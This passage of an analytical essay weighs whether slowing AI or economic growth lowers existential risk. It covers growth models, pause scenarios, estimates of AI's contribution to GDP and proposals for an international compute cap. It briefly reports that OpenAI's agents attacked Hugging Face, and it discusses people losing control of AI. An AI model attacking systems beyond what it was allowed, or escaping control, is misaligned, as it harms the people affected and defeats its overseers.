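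Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted his assumptions but thought they supported the opposite conclusion. She argued that economic growth without population growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that would have taken several people, which helps research that is hard to divide among people. Driverless cars, for example, would give a safety researcher more hours to think. In her view, growth is therefore more like gaining time than losing it.

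Grace is right about growth that saves everyone time, but less convincing about growth that brings more people and money into AI. That influx, however, has had little to do with the general growth rate. Since 2013 AI has expanded mainly because investors and engineers moved into it from elsewhere, which can also happen in a slowly growing economy.

Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many claims all being true. AI would have to be the main influence on the future and come fairly soon, its safety would have to depend on a theory of stable goals, and serial depth would have to be the main obstacle to that theory. Christiano gave each claim at most even odds and put the probability that all were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, even one that has already happened, look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. This is a fair warning,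 but the claim about serial theory has become less plausible because much safety research now consists of experiments on large models, which many people can run at once and which need a lot of computing power.

Other readers of the 2013 argument questioned the link between growth and caution. A new cold war might slow the world economy while speeding up military research. People who have become poorer may be less willing to cooperate and more willing to gamble on risky technology. The poorest countries contribute so little to AI research that holding back their growth would hurt them without delaying AI much.

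### The case for moving faster

The most developed case against a general slowdown is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They start with a model that contains only state risk. At technology level A, the hazard δ(A) is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. Technology advances at the rate Ȧ (read "A-dot").

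In a short time dt, the world runs a risk of δ(A)·dt. Adding this up over the whole future gives the cumulative hazard, X. In the same short time, technology advances by dA = Ȧ·dt, so dt = dA/Ȧ. Substituting this changes a sum over years into a sum over levels of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

chance of survival = e^(−X)

The risk the world accumulates at each level is the hazard there divided by the speed at which the world passes through. Halving the speed everywhere doubles the cumulative hazard, which squares the chance of survival. A world with an 80% chance of surviving at full speed would have a 64% chance at half speed. Faster progress can look reckless at the time because it may bring the world to a more dangerous level sooner, but the world has to pass through that level anyway and would also leave it sooner.

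This works only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run and a temporary change of speed can't prevent it. A permanent standstill also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard never falls. Aschenbrenner drew the same conclusion from an earlier version of the model, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety" (quoted in the forum post *Book Review*). But at a hazard of 0.1% a year, a world that stood still would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

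The argument also applies to fewer growth critics than it may seem to. Latouche's moratorium on innovation and H.F.'s world of 10,000 years without advanced AI would both halt technological progress for a while. Hickel's degrowth would not, since he wants better technology and less consumption.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. In their second model, technology sets the most a society could consume, and the society chooses what share of that amount, x, it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but risky process or by paying for pandemic monitoring. Consumption is then A·x, and the hazard is:

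δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α determines how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β determines how much a given sacrifice of consumption reduces the hazard. In the model, β must be larger than α. The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2, so a society that doubles its technology and consumes everything doubles its hazard. If it instead keeps consumption at the old level, so that nobody becomes poorer, x falls by half and the hazard falls to 2 × ¼ = ½ of what it was.

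Whether people make that choice depends on how much they value additional consumption. If an extra 1% of income matters less to rich people than to poor people, people lose less by giving it up as the economy grows, while survival remains as valuable as ever. In that case, people at first accept new dangers because they need the income, but later they spend heavily on safety and the hazard falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. If an extra 1% matters just as much to the rich, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and the long-run chance of survival is zero. Most economists' estimates suggest that it matters less to the rich, but they come from ordinary decisions about saving and work, so applying them to human extinction is a big extrapolation.

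In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1% a year and peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year standstill would also do little harm, since ten more years at 0.1% would lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 64.4%. The standstill would make up for that loss if it cut a separate 10% risk from the arrival of AI to 9%. The model is therefore consistent with Bostrom's view that a decade's delay might do little harm.

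In the model, degrowth would be a cut in x, because it gives up consumption to reduce danger. Large cuts in x are optimal once a society is rich enough, and Hickel would say that rich countries have reached that point. He would then disagree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly about when the sacrifice should begin.

### Transition risk in the model

A hazard that comes from developing technology, and not from having it, needs a different formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) describes what happens when many experiments take place at once. Dividing by Ȧ as before leaves a risk for each step of technology that is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). The effect of speed, if safety policy doesn't change, depends entirely on ζ:

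- If ζ is 1, speed cancels out. Each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Halting before the dangerous experiments lowers the risk, but merely slowing down doesn't.
- If ζ is more than 1, experiments are more dangerous when they come close together. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.
- If ζ is less than 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

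For AI, a value above 1 seems plausible. When companies train the next model before anyone understands the last one, a fault they would have found in the old model with more time can reappear in a stronger one.

A society that responds sensibly to danger will take more precautions when progress is faster. With the simulation's numbers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that a brief acceleration lowers transition risk unless ζ is above 5. But that threshold applies only after the society has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, around 2049 in the simulation. Until then, the threshold remains 1.

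The high threshold also depends on the assumption that one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works equally well for one laboratory or fifty, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Studying a new AI model is somewhere in between. A good method for reading a model's internal reasoning might work on all models of the same kind, but someone still has to test each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

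Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, adds that this rate can be finite if crowding experiments together is dangerous, but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. If the safest rate is above zero, a permanent standstill is not the safest option, but the safest rate could still be lower than the present one, in which case slowing down would reduce the risk. 2PM therefore goes too far in taking the paper as proof that slowing down is almost always a mistake.

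### Where the result fails

The model treats technology as a single quantity, so accelerating it brings everything forward, vaccines as well as viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a case where some protection improves with time, regardless of how fast technology grows. In their example the hazard is A·x, where x now stands for safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, so that x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, safety improves too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite, and the chance of survival is zero. Slowing down is therefore the right policy in this example.

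The case for a general slowdown is stronger the more safety depends on time rather than on wealth and technology. International treaties may depend mostly on time, since diplomats need years to negotiate inspections and build trust, and a bigger GDP doesn't obviously make them quicker. Safety research would be another example if Yudkowsky was right that much of it has to be done in sequence.

The model also assumes that society chooses its safety policy as one well-informed planner would. Carl Shulman criticised this assumption in a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, preserved as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In his view, the main obstacles to safety are failures to coordinate and to understand the risks. If people solved those problems, they could have high consumption and very little existential risk. Otherwise, governments may keep spending on dangerous weapons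 out of fear of conquest, however rich their citizens become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk.

This is the most damaging objection for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing because each fears that a competitor will get ahead, and the governments of the United States and China fear the same of each other. These fears do not arise because customers are too poor to care about safety, so another decade of growth would not remove them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a slowdown lowers the total risk only if policy fails so badly and for so long that the harm outweighs the benefits of growth. The present race may well be that severe, but nobody knows whether it will last.

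A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised another doubt, that the argument may fail when the peak of the hazard is very high, as it might be with human-level AI. In the model, however, a high peak makes speed more valuable, because each year spent there is more dangerous. The contributor's better point is that people could try to lower the peak by putting more of their existing resources into safety, which would reduce the danger without changing the growth rate.

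James Pethokoukis, an advocate of faster growth, applied the model to AI in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please! If reaching safe AI takes ten steps, he wrote, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to AI risks. He concluded that slowing AI might be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, and in their model growth lowers the risk largely because it brings stricter regulation sooner. Their argument against slowing everything doesn't settle whether to slow AI.

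### When slowing AI itself pays

A model of AI alone shows how much depends on using the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

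Gan separates the hazard of operating a model, which accrues every month, from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far developers advance, not how long they take. Slowing down adds months of the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged. If safety research achieves nothing and a regulator cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, the period lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. This is the same effect as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model.

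The result is very different if safety research works. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgements, an immediate 12-month pause with the freed computing power spent on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by 44 to 60 percentage points, depending mainly on how much of the early knowledge still applies to later models. As Gan emphasises, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator would have to choose a policy without knowing the most important number.

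The same question is harder to answer for the whole economy. An AI company that pauses can immediately move its engineers and chips to safety research. A general slowdown doesn't free any particular people for that work and may reduce its funding. If GDP growth fell by half, most of the slowdown would occur in offices and factories that have nothing to do with AI.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose the world faces a hazard of 0.2% a year from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and similar dangers until better technology ends it in 50 years. Superintelligent AI will arrive before then, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard over the 50 years is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1) × 0.90, or 81.4%.

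Now suppose that everything moves at half speed. The world needs 100 years to end the yearly hazard, but people prepare better for AI, so the risk from the AI transition falls to 5%. Survival is e^(−0.2) × 0.95, or 77.8%, which is worse than doing nothing. If only AI is delayed, by 20 years, and its risk still falls to 5%, other technologies end the yearly hazard on time and survival rises to 86.0%. Perhaps only AI can end the yearly hazard, for instance by designing a defence against every new virus. In that case, the delay adds 20 years of exposure and survival is 82.6%.

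| Policy | Years at 0.2% | AI's transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 50 | 10% | 81.4% |
| Everything at half speed | 100 | 5% | 77.8% |
| AI alone delayed by 20 years | 50 | 5% | 86.0% |
| AI alone delayed, and only AI can end the yearly hazard | 70 | 5% | 82.6% |

The yearly hazard matters most to the comparison between a general slowdown and no slowdown. Below about 0.11% a year, the general slowdown is safer. At 0.1%, the figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of survival would be 86.0% at half speed and 85.6% at full speed. The example's 0.2% is the rate *Book Review* uses to illustrate the danger of nuclear war. That is rather high for human extinction, since most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors.

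Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are close to the point where a general slowdown would switch from lowering total risk to raising it. He put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, and his figures for all other human-caused dangers add up to about 9%, or roughly 0.09% a year. On those figures, a general slowdown that halved AI's risk would lower total risk slightly. But Ord offered his figures as rough guesses, and some of the 9% comes from technologies not yet invented, whose risk is partly transition risk.

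Slowing down also makes more sense if the risk from AI is larger. If preparation always halves the transition risk, half speed is safer than full speed whenever that risk starts above about 17%. If the transition risk starts at 10% and the yearly hazard stays at 0.2%, preparation would have to cut the transition risk to about 0.5% for the general slowdown to be as safe as full speed, which would be a remarkable success for safety research.

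Critics of growth could object to the assumption that the yearly hazard stays the same when the economy slows. If a slower economy had fewer conflicts over resources and did less damage to the climate, the hazard might fall too. Halving it to 0.1% would cancel the effect of the extra 50 years, and the general slowdown would reach 86.0%, matching the best case for delaying AI alone. But slower growth could just as well raise the hazard, since governments under economic pressure sometimes turn to nationalism. Evidence on how growth affects the hazard would help the critics' case more than another argument about AI.

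Delaying AI alone can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If only AI can end the yearly hazard, a 20-year delay is worse than none if the hazard exceeds about 0.27% a year, or if the delay fails to bring the transition risk below 6.3%. At a hazard of 0.2% a year, a delay of more than 27 years is worse than none even if it halves the transition risk.

Still, it is hard for a general slowdown to lower risk more than delaying AI alone would. Both give people time to prepare, but the delay adds at most 20 years of exposure, while the slowdown adds 50. With the original numbers, the general slowdown would be safer only if delaying AI alone made AI's arrival more dangerous than it would have been with no delay. That might happen because of a compute overhang, or because a rival country ignored the moratorium and took the lead. People who expect either have a reason to prefer slowing everything,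 if that would also slow AI.

### What happened to AI in 2020

The first year of the Covid-19 pandemic is a rough test. World GDP fell by about 3% in 2020, according to the World Bank, in the deepest global recession since the Second World War. The *Global Carbon Budget* estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by 5.4%, or 1.9 billion tonnes. Planes stayed on the ground and factories closed, so the shock affected most of the activities that growth critics want to shrink.

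The pandemic did not noticeably slow AI. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that it later developed into ChatGPT. By OpenAI's figures, training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as T5, a large language model that Google had released the year before. Much of that training probably took place before the lockdowns, but DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a language model called Gopher in November and December 2020 with about twice the computation of GPT-3. Nvidia's sales to data centres more than doubled in the financial year that ended in January 2021, to $6.7 billion, although part of the increase came from buying another company.

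A 3% recession is very small compared with the growth of AI. Gan reports that the computation used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a recession cut the computing power available for training by 3%, growth at that rate would make up the loss in about eight days. Even a 50% cut would be made up in six months. But the whole economy needs about a year of normal growth to recover from a 3% fall. A general slowdown could therefore be very painful for most people and still barely delay the next model.

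The pandemic differed from a planned slowdown in ways that helped AI. Central banks cut interest rates, which made investing in technology companies cheaper, and people stuck at home used more online services. A government that wanted a smaller economy would not cut rates, and might also limit electricity use. AI has also become much more expensive. Training a model like GPT-3 cost a few million dollars in computing time, which a large company could afford in almost any recession. The leading companies now need far bigger data centres and investors willing to wait for profits, so a long slump that frightened those investors would probably slow AI much more than the pandemic did.

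Even then, AI might not slow as much as everything else. Companies short of money might cut other projects first, and governments might protect AI for military reasons. In the invented example, if the rest of technology moved at half speed while AI arrived on schedule with its full 10% risk, the world would be exposed to the yearly hazard for 100 years and have no extra time to prepare. Unless AI ended that hazard, the chance of survival would be 73.7%, lower than under any of the policies in the table.

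## Whether AI can be singled out

Most advocates of an AI pause like technology in general and make an exception for AI. Some supporters of growth answer that AI will soon drive most growth, so pausing AI means pausing growth. Some supporters of degrowth ask why people who would halt AI to avert a catastrophe won't even discuss shrinking the economy.

### The case for one exception

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The maker of thalidomide withdrew the drug in 1961, after it had injured thousands of babies, and governments phased out leaded petrol after decades of poisoning. This works as long as someone can still fix the problem, which nobody could do if AI systems escaped human control for good.

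Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, call it a category error to group AI with the steam engine and the smartphone. They argue that every technology so far has extended human brains and hands, whereas a superintelligence might have goals of its own and be better than people at achieving them. They compare humanity to the Neanderthals, who died out after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe. The comparison leaves out that developers have some influence over their systems' goals, whereas Neanderthals had none over those of *Homo sapiens*. But that influence is unreliable, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite it.

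Other technologies may have worst outcomes as bad as AI's. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged colleagues not to make any. Toby Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century, a third of his figure for AI. There is still reason to worry most about AI, because a microbe can't plan around the measures people take against it. But the argument for an AI exception would also justify exceptions for a few other fields.

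For now, most other progress could continue during an AI pause. Researchers can make better batteries without the next frontier model, and some of the most useful scientific AI is small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, took far less computation to train than GPT-3.

The cost of making an exception for AI depends on how long it lasts. Elmore and De Simone suggest resuming work on superintelligence only after the alignment problem has been solved and the world has trustworthy institutions, plans for mass job losses, broad public consent (perhaps through a global referendum) and a culture that thinks harder about the future. These conditions could take generations to meet. A two-year exception would be a small departure from a policy of growth, but a fifty-year exception might largely determine how fast the economy grows.

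### Differential technological development

The principle behind the exception is differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Bostrom doubted that people could prevent a useful technology forever while science continued, but thought they could influence which technologies were developed first.

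Suppose a machine that lets anyone print a virus arrives in 10 years and a reliable defence arrives in 15, leaving the world exposed for 5 years. If all technology develops at half speed, the machine arrives in 20 years and the defence in 30, so the exposure doubles to 10 years. Delaying only the machine by 5 years, or getting the defence 5 years sooner, removes the exposure.

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues distinguished three kinds of protective technology. For AI, a safety technology might be a way to read a model's internal reasoning, and a defensive technology might be software that repairs security flaws before an AI system can exploit them. A substitute provides the benefits of a dangerous technology with less of the danger. For example, a specialised tool might replace an autonomous agent.

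The principle requires people to recognise dangerous technologies in advance and to slow them without slowing the protective ones, and both are hard in AI. For example, researchers worried about safety, including Paul Christiano, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The technique also helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and so helped start the commercial race.

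The principle doesn't automatically mean that AI should come last, either. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. An advocate of pausing AI therefore has to show that a delay would reduce the risks from AI by more than it would increase other risks.

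### Barnett's electricity argument

Matthew Barnett, who feared in 2023 that an AI pause would last too long, made a more basic objection in 2026. (He is not the Barnett who wrote with Scher.) He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up with the aim of automating all work, so he has an interest in the outcome, though the argument doesn't depend on it. It runs as follows:

1. Pause advocates say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the one exception.
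2. AI that can replace human labour will raise the rate of economic growth tenfold or more.
3. AI will then be responsible for nearly all innovation and nearly all improvement in living standards.
4. Stopping AI will therefore mean stopping almost all progress, as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held back most later technologies.
5. The danger isn't a good reason for an exception, because earlier technologies also destroyed what people thought of as the world.

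The prediction of faster growth comes from simple economic models. A standard approximation, with weights close to the shares of income that go to capital and labour, is:

growth of output ≈ growth of productivity + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of the workforce

In rich countries the workforce grows by less than 1% a year, so the last term is small. Suppose AI systems could do any job, and the workforce including them grew by 30% a year because companies kept building more computers. The last term alone would then add 18 percentage points to growth. Having more AI systems doing research would also raise productivity.

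The main doubt concerns jobs that AI can't do. If AI did nine-tenths of all work for free but every product still needed people for the other tenth, output could rise at most tenfold, however many AI workers there were. Even so, a tenfold rise over 30 years would mean growth of 8% a year, several times the normal rate. Barnett's prediction is speculative, but an AI pause would be expensive even if only part of it came true.

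The electricity analogy is less convincing. Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, and their share didn't pass half until around 1919. A two-year pause in 1880 would have made little difference to anyone's life, though a fifty-year pause would have been a disaster. A halt to training would also leave existing models in service, so it would be more like a halt to designing more powerful generators while electricians went on wiring houses.

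Barnett says the pause advocates' position will grow less credible as AI accounts for more of growth. If so, a pause would sacrifice less growth now than later, and his argument counts more against waiting until AI runs the economy than against pausing before it does. His argument also doesn't show that AI is safe, because a system that could do nearly all the world's research would be the kind that pause advocates fear.

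### AI's share of growth today

AI can contribute to growth by being built or by being used, and the difference matters for Barnett's argument. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts towards GDP that year even if the computers never do anything useful. When AI lets an office do the same work in half the time, the gain can last. Barnett's prediction is about gains from using AI, but nearly all the large figures in the news are for spending on building it.

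Imports make the spending figures hard to read. Economists add up GDP as:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

An American company that buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan adds $1 million to investment and $1 million to imports. The net effect on American GDP is zero, because Americans didn't make the servers. An estimate that counts only the investment can therefore greatly exaggerate AI's contribution.

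*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve employees, combines spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusts for trade. By its estimates, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this spending added 0.75 percentage points to US growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset 0.61 points of that. In the next quarter, the contribution after imports was 0.73 points. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, made three calculations for the bank ING and concluded that AI accounts for about a third of US growth. The research firm Capital Economics gives a much lower estimate, reported in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). The highest recent estimate is 1.3 percentage points, from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, reported in EconoTimes'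 *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman of Harvard University, technology and software investment before imports | First half of 2025 | 92% |
| ING, broadest measure, before imports | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| ING, preferred measure, after net imports | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 36% |
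| Federal Reserve staff, after net imports | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points |
| Federal Reserve staff, after net imports | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points |
| Capital Economics | 2025, and expected for 2026 | About 0.3 points a year |
| Torsten Slok, Apollo | Recent growth, as of November 2026 | About 1.3 points |

Forecasters expect the American economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026. Capital Economics' figure would be about a ninth of that, and Slok's would be half. AI's percentage share of growth is especially misleading when total growth is low. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so AI's 0.14 points were about 70% of it. In the next quarter, AI contributed five times as many points, but they made up only about a third of growth.

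Imports can also make AI's contribution to growth look too small. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by business investment in AI, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) claimed that AI investment was holding growth back, because imports of AI equipment had subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. But the accounts also add the same equipment as investment or inventory, which cancels out the subtraction.

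None of these figures measures how much growth would disappear if AI investment stopped, because some of the money, workers and electricity would go to other projects. Knightley thinks spending on technology has displaced other business investment, which fell year on year for six consecutive quarters to early 2026. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would reduce GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points, though growth could fall further if lower share prices made rich households spend less. A halt to frontier training wouldn't stop all AI investment, because companies would still want data centres to run existing models.

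There is little sign yet of the productivity gains Barnett predicts. Soto and colleagues compared American industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed ones. The trends have been fairly consistent over time, though, so AI hasn't clearly widened the gap. Experiments find that individual workers finish particular tasks faster with AI. But a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for someone to approve it, in which case the company gains less than the programmer does.

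Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also at the Federal Reserve, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026, and models have improved since. New technologies have also often taken years to affect productivity statistics.

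Wall Street expects AI to contribute less to US growth in 2027. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports forecasts of 1.9 to 2.5% growth that year, as AI spending rises more slowly. Barnett could still be right, because a building boom can fade before the productivity gains arrive, as happened with railways and the internet. But AI does not yet drive most growth, even in the United States, so stopping it in 2026 would not be like halting technology as a whole.

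### Growth during a pause, and its price

Pause advocates can also answer that existing models would keep spreading. Carollo and colleagues write that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a lot of growth could come from applying existing models. One reader who discussed Barnett's argument with him predicted that growth would rise above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, because companies would adapt it to robots and other uses. The reader expected robots to take over at least 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause.

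Barnett was very sceptical. He pointed out that many pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need to train their machines and simulate training environments. He is right that the design of the pause matters. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect most robot companies, while a general shortage of chips would raise costs for all of them. The forecast of 5% growth is a guess, and the evidence on productivity so far gives it little support.

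Another answer is that someone who favours growth but thinks AI might kill everyone can, without contradiction, give up some growth to reduce that chance, just as a person who likes driving can accept a speed limit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, societies become more willing to make this trade as they get richer.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it improves safety. Besides its economic cost, a pause might delay cures for diseases. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, a two-year delay would result in 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A 20-year delay would have to reduce it by 7.5 points,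 which is more than some estimates of the total risk.

This calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. For anyone who gives them much weight, a far smaller reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay. The calculation also assumes that AI's medical benefits arrive only with the dangerous systems. If smaller, specialised models could provide many of those benefits, the pause would delay fewer of them. Still, advocates of a very long pause need to believe either that it would greatly reduce the risk or that future people count for a lot.

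### AI as humanity's successor

Barnett's last premise is moral, and his economic argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks people equate human extinction with the end of the world only because they ignore other minds. He argues that a tribe of hunter-gatherers might have seen farming as the end of the world too, and farming peoples did wipe out whole hunter-gatherer cultures. Yet much of what people now value came later. He thinks AI systems would be a new class of sapient beings, and that most of the interesting and valuable events of the future will happen among digital people.

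Barnett expects humans and AI to coexist peacefully, welcomes efforts to make that more likely, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AI turned violent. He isn't calling for human extinction, but he is happy to risk losing the present way of life in exchange for progress.

One objection is that the people who took up farming expected their own children to benefit. Barnett admitted that they understood less about the trade they were making than people do today, but thought it had turned out well. Another critic replied that most hunter-gatherers never made the trade, because farmers outnumbered and displaced them. Barnett answered that most of humanity isn't deciding whether to build AI either. That is true, but it supports asking people's permission more than it supports going ahead without it.

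Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or ever will. If they don't, a world of AI systems without people would have nobody to enjoy it. If they do, developers may be about to create huge numbers of beings without knowing how to treat them well. Both possibilities give anyone who shares Barnett's concern for digital minds a reason to want more time. Critics also doubt that an AI willing to kill everyone would be a worthy successor, even if it had feelings.

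### The parallel with degrowth

Critics of growth accuse pause advocates of inconsistency. One critic belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others and in which many people worry about AI. The critic noticed that members dismissed degrowth by saying that growth is good and can't be stopped anyway, but complained when other people used the same arguments against an AI pause. At the time, a search of the movement's forum returned 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI".

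The usual reply is that two arguments can have the same form and yet differ in whether their premises are true. The case for stopping something to prevent a catastrophe needs roughly these premises:

- The activity carries a serious risk of irreversible catastrophe.
- Stopping it would greatly reduce that risk.
- No cheaper measure would work as well.
- Enough people would accept the halt, and someone could enforce it.

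A person can believe all four claims about frontier AI and doubt most of them about economic growth. Climate change could do enormous damage, but most researchers consider it unlikely to cause human extinction. There are also cheaper ways to cut emissions than halting growth, since several countries have cut theirs while their economies grew. One defender of the AI pause said they would favour degrowth policies if there were about 12 years left and a more than 10% chance of a climate catastrophe on the scale they feared from AI. This is consistent, because they apply the same test to AI and to growth and reach different answers.

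The critic replied that climate change is only one of the environmental limits the world is exceeding, and that hardly anyone in the movement had examined the others. The search results support this complaint, but they show unequal attention rather than inconsistency. The charge of inconsistency does apply to anyone whose only objection to degrowth is that voters would never accept it. That person has to explain why the American and Chinese governments would accept an AI pause when both rejected Amodei's much milder proposal.

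A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. Degrowth would take away things people in rich countries already have, while an AI pause would only withhold models they have never used. This explanation was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Knightley estimates that the rise in household wealth since ChatGPT's release adds about $144 billion a year to American consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. Crediting AI with the whole rise is generous, but a pause that caused share prices to fall would take money from people who already have it. Many of them are influential, since the richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of America's wealth.

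### Why training is easier to control than growth

Economic growth comes from the decisions of millions of businesses and billions of customers, so no single place or company controls it. A central bank can slow an economy by raising interest rates, but people lose their jobs as a result, and the bank can't choose which activities shrink. Governments have more control over physical inputs. The European Union caps emissions from about 10,000 power stations and factories, and those emissions have fallen by about half since 2005. Such a cap is the most enforceable part of the degrowth programme, though it limits emissions rather than GDP, which can keep growing.

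Frontier training depends on far fewer companies. Only a handful of developers can afford it, and they mostly use chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. To find out who could train a frontier model, a government could start by asking these suppliers for their customer lists.

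### How a compute cap would work

A compute cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is counted in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses, and the speed of a data centre is the number it can perform per second. A data centre that performed 10²⁰ FLOPs per second would reach 10²⁵ in about 28 hours.

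*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with two limits. Countries would regulate the development and use of systems trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP, and prohibit those trained with more than 10²⁴. They would report the locations of their large collections of AI chips, allow outsiders to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training, and practise stopping a training run quickly. A conference would review the limits at least once a year. The prohibition is very strict, but it is still a moratorium, because a future international agency could lift it if the agency had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

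Training GPT-3 took about a third of the computation the treaty would allow, but training GPT-4 almost certainly took far more than the cap. The draft bans the use and possession of systems above the cap, so it would have made GPT-4, then ChatGPT's best model, illegal. Today it would also apply to everyone who has downloaded the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft also counts only 32-bit operations, a precise format that developers now seldom use for most of training, so read literally it would exempt most of the computation in a modern training run. A redraft could easily correct this, but companies would look for similar gaps in any treaty.

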